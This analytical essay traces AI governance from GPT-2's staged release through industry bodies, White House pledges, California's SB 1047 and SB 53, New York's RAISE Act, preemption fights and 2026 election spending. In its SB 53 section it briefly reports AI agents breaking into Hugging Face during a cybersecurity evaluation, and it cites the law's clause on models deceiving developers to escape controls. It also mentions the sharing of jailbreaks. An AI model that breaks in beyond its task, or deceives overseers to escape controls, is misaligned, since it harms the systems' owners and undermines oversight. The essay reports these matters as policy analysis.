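Each company does best by doing what the other does. If company A thinks company B will test with probability p, testing is worth 10p + 2(1 − p) to A, and cutting corners is worth 8p + 4(1 − p). Testing is better when p is above one half, so the norm can hold without an enforcer if each company thinks the other will probably follow it. Regular meetings where they show each other their work might be enough to convince them.

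If the reward for undercutting a careful rival rises from 8 to 12, perhaps because the first good model captures the market, cutting corners is worth 8p + 4 to A and testing only 8p + 2, where p is the probability A gives to B testing. A therefore does better by cutting corners however much it trusts B. The same is true for B, so both companies cut corners and get 4 each, when they could have had 10 each by testing. Meetings can't change this, but a penalty of 3 for cutting corners would make testing the better choice for both.

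Companies deal with each other repeatedly, which helps them cooperate because a company that cheats this year can expect retaliation next year. But Askell and colleagues noted that very fast progress would make the race more like a single-round game. It may also be unclear whether a company has kept an agreement.

Two American schemes for industry self-regulation differ in their government backing. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects nuclear plants and has an agreement with the federal regulator, which can impose meaningful sanctions. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme lacks that backing, and scholars generally consider it less successful. This casts some doubt on the hope that industry would settle its norms before governments acted, since the scheme considered more successful relied on government support.

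### GPT-2 and the first publication norm

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs, and withheld the full version. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman and colleagues (2019) explained that OpenAI's concerns included fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. The company released the model in four sizes, measured in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts): 124 million in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. It looked for signs of misuse during this period. This "staged release" could work only if nobody else published an equivalent model before OpenAI did.

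*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, by Toby Shevlane, then a doctoral student at Oxford, draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research, most of them unnamed. Shevlane found that several companies followed OpenAI's schedule for releasing GPT-2, although no rule required it. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs both held back their larger models. AI21, an Israeli company, thought the danger of fake news was exaggerated but respected the people who worried about it. Nvidia trained a model more than five times as large as GPT-2 and published only the code, a decision that an OpenAI interviewee attributed to fear of bad publicity.

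Connor Leahy, who later campaigned against superintelligence, was an undergraduate in Germany when he built his own version of GPT-2 and announced that he would release it. OpenAI's head of policy called him to explain the risks, but he still leaned toward releasing it. Then a researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, told him that releasing GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm. The researcher argued that the important thing was to establish a habit of caution before more dangerous systems arrived, and Leahy immediately changed his mind.

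On 20 August 2019, OpenAI reported that coordination was "difficult, but possible". More than five groups had told the company that they had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had released a full-sized version. Two days later, two graduate students at Brown University released one. In September, a Salesforce team released CTRL, which they described as the largest language model yet made public (Keskar and colleagues, *CTRL*, 2019).

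Google's cloud-computing team gave Leahy about $43,000 worth of free computing and gave the Brown students about $500,000 worth. The students said they wasted most of theirs. One of them told Shevlane that Google wanted to promote its own chips, which at the time made such models much easier to train than Nvidia's did. But a few months later, Google's researchers withheld a chatbot model of their own, partly because of safety concerns.

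Shevlane calls OpenAI's staged release a partial success that kept a comparable model from malicious users for about four to seven months. OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse, so the delay may not have prevented much harm. The norm of staged release held best among companies, which had managers who could block a release and a reputation to protect. Students and university researchers had more to gain from publishing, and nobody could easily stop them.

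The next model, GPT-3, was much more expensive to reproduce, and OpenAI sold access to it without publishing the model. Because secrecy had also become profitable, it is difficult to credit the norm for later restraint. Staged release did not become reliable elsewhere either. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but the model leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023).

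### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI was the natural place to turn one company's experiment into a shared rule. Technology companies including Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in September 2016. VentureBeat reported that by October 2020 it had more than 100 member organisations, over half of them nonprofit, civic or human rights groups. It brings members together and looks for agreement, but it cannot impose a policy on them. Cihon had hoped it would also send people to standards committees.

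In March 2019 the Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner at which researchers and managers played the review panel of an imaginary company, deciding whether to publish inventions such as a tool for finding software vulnerabilities. In *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley reported a survey of 20 researchers taken after the dinner. One group thought openness was almost always best, another favoured review before publication, and a third preferred sharing within trusted circles. Despite these differences, they agreed that any restrictions should be the same across the field.

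The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations. It asked researchers to report more about their work and discuss its possible harms. It asked research managers to review projects earlier and praise people who found problems, and conferences to consider harm in peer review and send risky papers to a separate review. The white paper acknowledged that the field still had no consensus. It left common rules for deploying products to future work, although OpenAI had by then been selling access to GPT-3 for almost a year. The Partnership published guidance on deploying large models in October 2023, three months after leading companies made safety promises at the White House.

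There is little evidence that the Partnership changed a release. Salesforce consulted the Partnership's staff about CTRL and then published the model anyway. The best evidence of influence concerns a senior manager at a major lab who had recently designed its review process for publications. According to a Partnership employee, the manager left the 2019 dinner keen to look into adding a check for malicious uses. Shevlane doesn't report whether the lab added one. He also couldn't interview the researchers who built several models that Google, Microsoft and Facebook had quietly withheld, so some influence may have gone unrecorded.

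Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year. It had joined hoping to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms". In its resignation letter, it said that civil society's role was shrinking and that the Partnership had not changed its member companies' attitudes. Access Now also wanted outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition, which a body seeking consensus with technology companies was unlikely to support. It therefore left partly over policy, but its complaint about influence fits what happened with CTRL.

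### A forum for developers only

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's *Membership* page requires proof that a company can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, which excludes the civic groups that made up most of the Partnership. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it. The Forum says it does not lobby.

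A small group of similar companies can discuss things they would never tell a hundred organisations. In March 2025, after 20 months, all the members signed an agreement to exchange three kinds of information, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards)
- threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models
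- dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published a year later, reports that members had shared all three kinds and had used the material to improve their safeguards. It mentions collections of jailbreaks and documents on handling dangerous prompts, but gives no figures and no example of a company delaying a model. The Forum also planned to try sharing with non-member companies. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer legal protection for sharing information, including with governments.

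This cooperation resembles the first payoff table. A company that warns a rival about a new jailbreak loses little and may get a useful warning in return. Delaying a profitable model is closer to the second table, and the Forum's agreement includes no commitment to do that. Outsiders can't check how well the exchange works, but anyone could read the Partnership's recommendations and complain that companies ignored them.

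### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect them from theft, share information about risks and report publicly on what their models could do. More companies joined over the following year, ending with Apple.

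*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%.

That doesn't show the Forum made its members more responsible. Large developers have more staff to write safety reports, and the Forum admits only companies that have already acknowledged the risks. One of the eight commitments was to set up or join a body for sharing safety practices, so membership itself counted towards keeping the promises.

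The low scores are also ambiguous, since a company may do good work without publishing it. The study found the pledges so vague that it was often unclear what a company had to do, and the White House had created no way to monitor progress or inform the public. In Askell and colleagues' terms, rivals could not easily tell who was cooperating, so even companies willing to match each other's efforts had little evidence of what the others were doing.

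### The accord of September 2026

President Trump's administration returned to voluntary pledges on 29 September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the message to the companies: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

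The accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December the White House published dates that the companies had agreed with its AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported:

| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
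| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls into effect, and try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that the company is complying |

These steps are easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments because they are concrete tasks with deadlines, such as hiring an auditor by New Year. But the companies can meet every deadline without changing how they build a model, because they write their own minimum standards and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

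An audit would still be useful if rivals believed it. In the first payoff table, it could raise p above one half and make careful testing the better choice for everyone. If the rewards are closer to those in the second table, someone also has to impose a penalty, but the accord is voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, which would bring it closer to the nuclear industry's scheme.

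### Did these bodies make norms?

Industry bodies and voluntary pledges mostly recorded what some participants already did. OpenAI began staged release before the Partnership discussed it, and the 2021 white paper cites that release as one of the pilots it drew on. Several companies that signed the 2026 accord already had safety teams, and some had published safety frameworks years earlier.

Writing a practice down can still change the behaviour of companies that lag behind, and it gives critics a standard to hold them to. To show such a change in behaviour, researchers would need a company that adopted a practice after joining a body or signing a pledge, and evidence that it wouldn't have done so otherwise. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs nearly fit, but they were following the example of OpenAI, which had acted without waiting for an industry agreement.

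The Forum's information-sharing agreement is the clearest exception. It needed common legal terms to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, which no company could have arranged alone. The accord may produce another exception if it leads companies that have no outside auditors to hire some. It would face a harder test if auditors criticized a model, because the company could keep selling the model without breaking any promise in the December timetable.

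## US states and party politics

The White House accord has no legal force, but California can already fine a large AI developer for breaking its own published safety framework. State legislatures passed the first American statutes on frontier AI safety, and by 2026 AI groups were spending tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections. The governance texts of 2018–2021 contain very little about either development.

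### What the early texts expected

Dafoe gave domestic and mass politics a section of his 2018 agenda. He asked whether regulating or taxing AI companies could become a goal of political campaigns, as he thought was already happening in Europe. As an example of what an alarmed public can do, he cited Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. The Eisenhower administration did not want a space race and tried to persuade Americans that the launch was unimportant, but within months the public reaction had changed US technology policy.

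But Dafoe thought these questions mattered less if artificial general intelligence arrived within about ten years. Anyone who expected it before 2028 could therefore concentrate on labs and national governments. By 2026, however, AI companies and their investors were already trying to influence congressional primaries.

Career guides directed people to Washington. In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, Brundage (2017) advised readers to treat state and local government jobs mainly as a way to gain experience, except in prominent places such as California, which might set an example for other states or the federal government. For *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* (2019), 80,000 Hours interviewed senior US government officials, federal employees and congressional staff, among others. In the 2023 revision of *Working in US AI policy* (2019), 80,000 Hours expected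 the most influential jobs to be senior ones in the federal government and Congress. It treated party politics partly as a career risk, since an appointee of one party's administration might struggle to get a job in the other's. By November 2025, its newer guide, *The US AI policy landscape*, included major states among the places to work.

Siegmann and Anderljung came closest to predicting what happened. In 2022 they mentioned a possible "California Effect", in which California's AI rules would influence federal ones, though their report was about EU regulation.

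Most of this advice assumed that national-security officials, company leaders and a few experts would make the important decisions about frontier AI. Muehlhauser's 2021 list of likely decision-makers included no governors or state legislators. The assumption was reasonable at the time, because states do not run export controls or negotiate with China, and few voters had heard of large language models. But several leading developers are based in California, and a state can regulate companies that do business there unless federal law prevents it. California and New York also had Democratic majorities large enough to pass AI bills, while Congress passed almost none.

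### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, was one of its sponsors. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer would also have had to:

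- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours
- protect employees who reported dangers

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. So did Nancy Pelosi and eight other Democratic members of Congress from California. Opponents feared that developers of open models would be liable for what other people did with them, and many argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead. Wiener dropped a proposed new state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred, but most opponents did not change their position.

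The legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, regardless of what people used them for. He argued that a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that the law could give the public a false sense of security.

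Newsom was right that training compute is only a rough guide to danger. But a year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so this objection was probably not the deciding reason for his veto. The two bills differed more in what they required of developers.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked for advice from a group of experts co-led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener built SB 53 around those ideas.

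New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act the same month. The bill that State Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote was stricter than SB 53 and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
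|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | 10^26 operations; main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Main duties | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly outside audit | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models | Publish and follow a safety framework; report to a new state office |
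| Can it forbid a release? | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The supporters accepted much lower penalties in SB 53 than they had sought in SB 1047. For a developer that spent $1 billion on computing to train a model, a first serious violation of SB 1047 could have cost $100 million and a later one $300 million. Under SB 53, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

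SB 53 faced only a modest test in its first year. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. No fine seems to have followed. But the dispute was possible only because OpenAI had published the framework and the law required the company to follow it. The RAISE Act had not yet taken effect.

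The break-in at Hugging Face that July exposed a gap in SB 53. The law counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation and nobody was physically hurt, so the law probably did not require a report, even though the break-in was one of the clearest warnings so far.

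California instead sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A lawsuit can cover conduct that legislators did not think to list, and it can cost a company far more than $1 million. However, it comes after the damage, and a court may take years to decide what counts as adequate. The state attorney general had already used existing powers over charities to change OpenAI's restructuring plan, so this was the second time in two years that the office had put pressure on the company.

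### The contest over preemption

Congress can override state AI laws, because under the US Constitution a valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. This is called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large tax and spending bill. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported another attempt that November, which Congress also did not pass.

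President Trump then tried without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) gives the main steps:

- 11 December 2025: Executive Order 14365 tells the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- 20 March 2026: The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
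- 1 July 2026: The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, seeks comments on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

None of these is a statute. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel state laws. EPIC campaigns for such laws, but Butler's claim about the executive order is well founded. A president can sue a state or withhold some money from it, but cannot repeal its laws.

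Pressure on states may still work without a court victory. In 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement on 14 May 2026 that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits were probably only part of the reason for the change, since Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

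In 2026, members of Congress offered the states more in return for limits on their AI laws. On 4 June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft would also require audits of the leading labs twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

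Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with two of these three areas. States could still apply their general laws, protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. A case like California's against OpenAI might therefore survive insofar as it rests on general law.

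On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would remain. If the federal law required companies to report an incident within ten days, New York's 72-hour rule would stand, but California's usual 15-day limit would be replaced. A federal ceiling would replace both with ten days. For many other rules it would be harder to tell whether the state or federal version was stricter, and Broadband Breakfast notes that somebody would have to decide.

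By September 2026 members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but warned that legislation might take time. Congress had passed no preemption statute by the end of November. SB 53 had therefore survived its first year of federal opposition, whereas President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office.

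The California Effect is also becoming visible. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and the main federal bill covers much of the same ground. But California's example could lead to a federal law that prevents states from going further, which would disappoint many people who worked to pass SB 1047.

### Election spending in 2026

Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, did much of the AI-related election spending in 2026. Leading the Future, funded largely by an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors, opposed strict state AI rules. Public First supported candidates who favoured AI safeguards and received $20 million from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI.

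Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked the two networks' spending for The Intercept, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the figures. The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, more than two-fifths of it ($21.3 million) on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June.

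The result does not show that the money defeated Bores, because both networks were spending and Lasher was a strong candidate. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". But other state legislators could see what might happen to them if they wrote a similar bill, and that deterrent may have been worth the money to Leading the Future.

The industry was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on it and still had $34 million in cash. Contested general-election races had received only 5% of all direct spending by AI super PACs. Sledge attributes the change in tactics to a backlash from voters in both parties.

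Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans backed by the AI industry's super PACs lost on 3 November. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but the group had an obvious interest in saying so. Democrats won control of Congress, and many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements.

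Win rates can also overstate a group's influence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, backed candidates who were already likely to win. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones. White puts combined spending by crypto and AI groups at $250 million, of which $170 million came from crypto, leaving about $80 million for AI. She argues that this money influences Congress mainly because members fear it will be used against them. Crypto groups spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, but he won, which gives members somewhat less reason to fear such spending.

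### Votes against data centres

On the same day, voters opposed data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that anger over data centres had also helped Democrats win races for Congress.

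These votes show that AI can mobilise people who have never read a paper on catastrophic risk, but they do much less to reduce that risk. A town that rejects a data centre does not change how anyone tests a model, and the company can usually build elsewhere. If hundreds of towns refused, computing capacity might grow more slowly, leaving more time for safety work, but developers might also move to countries with weaker rules. Muehlhauser's question about whether a policy would do good or harm applies here too, although the voters were deciding about their own water and electricity.

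### Who made AI a party issue

Leicht gave advocates part of the blame. In Europe, he argued, those who wanted rules for general-purpose AI ended up defending the whole AI Act beside groups that industry and right-wing parties disliked. He saw a similar danger in California, where opponents could portray SAG-AFTRA and other supporters of SB 1047 as protecting their own jobs. In Washington, advocates had relied on an executive order from a Democratic president.

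The politics of SB 1047 fit this account badly. A Democrat wrote the bill, and a Democratic governor vetoed it after leading Democrats in Congress asked him to. Musk, who supported it, was campaigning for Trump at the time. Leicht himself conceded that the bill's sincere supporters came from across the political spectrum. He also noted that many left-leaning civil society groups attacked safety testing rules, arguing that they favoured the largest companies.

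Colorado is better evidence that the conflict would have happened anyway. Its law dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, not with catastrophic risk, yet it was the law that xAI and the Justice Department challenged in court. Similarly, the crypto industry built a large election fund once regulation threatened its profits, even though it had no equivalent of the AI safety movement to provoke it. Investors with billions of dollars in AI had at least as much reason to do so, and local residents would have been angry about electricity bills without any prompting from think tanks.

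Voters are less divided than politicians. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Also in 2025, Gallup found that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to keep AI safety and data security rules even if they slowed development. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

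Republicans and Democrats differ more in their trust in the government. Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Trump was president at the time, so the difference may have more to do with him than with AI.

Economic stakes therefore explain most of the conflict, but advocacy helped determine where it took place. Leading the Future had many possible opponents in 2026 and chose to make an example of a man who had written a frontier safety bill. Republicans who wrote such bills also met opposition. In February 2026 the White House opposed a Utah transparency bill for AI developers, sponsored by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican.

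## How much can be learned from how things turned out

Alex Bores lost his primary and SB 53 survived its first year, but neither result alone shows whether the strategy behind it was good. Something else may have caused the result, or it might have happened anyway. A sensible plan can also fail through bad luck. The British AI Security Institute, one of the field's strongest claims to success, is a good case for examining these problems.

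### Who shaped the British institute

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to look for causes within a single case. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sorts evidence by how much a claim depends on it. A claim must pass a hoop test to stay in consideration, but passing doesn't prove it. In the paper's Sherlock Holmes example, one suspect owned a possible murder weapon, which kept him under suspicion but didn't prove his guilt. Passing a smoking-gun test comes close to proving a claim, while failing one does the claim little harm, because most guilty people are never caught holding the gun. Stronger evidence would prove one explanation and rule out all the others, but evaluators rarely find it, according to BetterEvaluation, a guide to evaluation methods.

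Bennett (2014) points out that these tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Some invented numbers show how they differ, for a claim that starts at 50%:

| | Hoop test | Smoking-gun test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | 95% | 20% |
| Chance of finding it if the claim is false | 60% | 1% |
| Belief in the claim after finding it | 61% | 95% |
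| Belief in the claim after looking and not finding it | 11% | 45% |

The claim that prepared experts shaped the British institute could mean that they got the government to found it, or that they influenced how it worked afterwards.

If they influenced the founding, at least one of them must have had ministers' attention before the government announced its taskforce in April 2023. The best candidate is Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advised the technology secretary. According to a UK government progress report on the taskforce, he paused his PhD to join the department that April, and in June he was still its only frontier AI researcher among roughly 1,500 civil servants. But UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (August 2024) reported that he had advised the department and its predecessor for two years. He passes the hoop test if he started in 2022, but he may have arrived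 too late to affect the announcement if he started in April 2023.

It is also unclear whether Rajkumar counts as the kind of expert the field was preparing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile, *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, lists AI research in Montreal and software jobs at startups before he entered government, so his background seems to have been mostly technical.

Strong evidence that the field influenced Britain's taskforce would be a memo from before April 2023 in which somebody from the field proposed it in terms that ministers then adopted. RAND's drafts for Biden's executive order are close to this, but nobody seems to have published an equivalent for Britain. The British evidence is testimony. Rajkumar wrote that he had spent two years creating the institute and the Bletchley summit, and the progress report credits him with having "materially influenced" British efforts.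 People involved in a project often praise it and each other, so this testimony supports the claim only slightly.

There are also other explanations. TIME reports that Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who knew the heads of the leading AI companies, helped design the taskforce in spring 2023. It was modelled on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce, according to both TIME and the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, proposed a similar laboratory called Sentinel, described in *Tony Blair Institute AI Safety Work*. The foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment".

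These explanations don't rule out the field's influence. In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends work by Sherry Zaks showing that rival explanations can be compatible. For example, ministers could have acted in 2023 because of ChatGPT and chosen to test models because of their advisers.

The claim about the institute's later work is better supported. It requires people from the field to have held posts with some authority while the institute was choosing its methods, and they did. Jade Leung became its chief technology officer and then also the prime minister's AI adviser (Markson 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Computer Weekly reported that Paul Christiano joined the taskforce's advisory board, along with Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Minutes showing that the institute adopted a test because Leung or Christiano argued for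 it would nearly settle the matter. Even without them, Leung very likely influenced the institute's technical work as its chief technology officer.

### What would have happened anyway

Suppose Britain had a 60% chance of founding the institute without any help from the field. Its supporters then raised the chance by at most 40 percentage points. If the institute is worth 100 units of some benefit, they can claim credit for at most 40. A donor who gave them £10 million would have paid at least £250,000 per unit, not the £100,000 that full credit would imply.

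That calculation assumes the institute would have been equally good without the supporters. If it would have been worth only 70 units, perhaps because nobody knew how to test a model, the expected value without them is 0.6 × 70 = 42 units, and their contribution rises to 58. Experts may deserve much of the credit for making an institute useful even if they did little to get it founded.

Shares of credit don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose the institute was certain to be created with Clifford, Rajkumar and Rishi Sunak's office all involved, but would have had only a 60% chance if any one of them had been missing. Each could honestly claim to have made a 40-point difference, and a donor who added the claims together would count 120 points for one institute. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt warned about dishonest claims of credit. They wrote that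 many groups present themselves as the decisive force behind a new law, but that no successful campaign is the work of one organisation.

Nobody can observe the 60%, and other countries are a poor guide to it. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) counts seven more institutes founded in the two years after Bletchley, in the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) adds Australia and China. But these governments could copy Britain, so their decisions reveal little about what Britain would have done with no example and no advisers.

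Asking people today is unreliable too. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told some people how an episode had ended and asked them to estimate how likely that ending would have seemed to people who hadn't been told. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities that uninformed people actually gave. This hindsight bias suggests that anyone now estimating how likely the institute was to be created anyway will tend to guess too high.

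### Good decisions with bad results

People make a related error even when they know the true odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead.

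The students read this case twice, with other cases in between. The operation succeeded in one version, and the man died in the other. The physician had the same information both times, but the average rating was 0.85 after a success and −0.05 after a death. Across all the matched pairs, the gap averaged 0.70 points. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs, lower in 9%, and the same in the rest.

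Three further experiments tested possible explanations, all with a scale from −30 to 30:

- In the second, 41 students also rated the importance of arguments for and against each decision. After a good result, the arguments in favour seemed more important, but only for some of the physicians' decisions, so this explains part of the bias at most.
- The third used bets, where nobody could suspect that the decision-maker knew something extra. A man who turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, he scored 15.1 when the bet would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.
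- In the fourth, 29 people read that the physician had no further information. Baron and Hershey used the ratings only of those who said that results should not count. Good results still added 2.9 points on average.

Knowing about the bias may not be enough to avoid it. After the first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight people about it. Seven said results should not affect their ratings, but they showed the bias anyway. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated that experiment online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of a case. The effect was larger, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and it was still 0.64 among people who said results should not matter.

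Baron and Hershey accept that results can be informative. If a judge can't tell what a decision-maker knew, a disaster is some evidence of carelessness. Repeated results can also reveal unknown odds, as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck shows what is in it. But much of the thinking behind the 2018–2021 strategies was published, so a judge can examine it directly.

Reporting rules for frontier models, for example, were put into an executive order, which a new president could revoke. That risk was clear before the 2024 election, and two RAND researchers pointed it out that April. Supporters who had no fallback can fairly be criticised for that, as they could have been if Kamala Harris had won, but not for failing to predict Donald Trump's victory. The order may also have been the best option available, since Congress was passing almost nothing on AI.

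### How far one case should change a belief

Suppose somebody gives even odds that a theory of impact is sound, and thinks a certain success is 60% likely if it is and 30% likely if it isn't. When the success happens, their belief should become:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 ÷ 0.45 = 67%

Suppose a theory starts with a 50% chance of being right, and success is 60% likely if it is right and 30% likely if it is wrong. Although success is twice as likely under the theory, one success still leaves a one-in-three chance that the theory is wrong. A failure would lower the chance that it is right to 36%.

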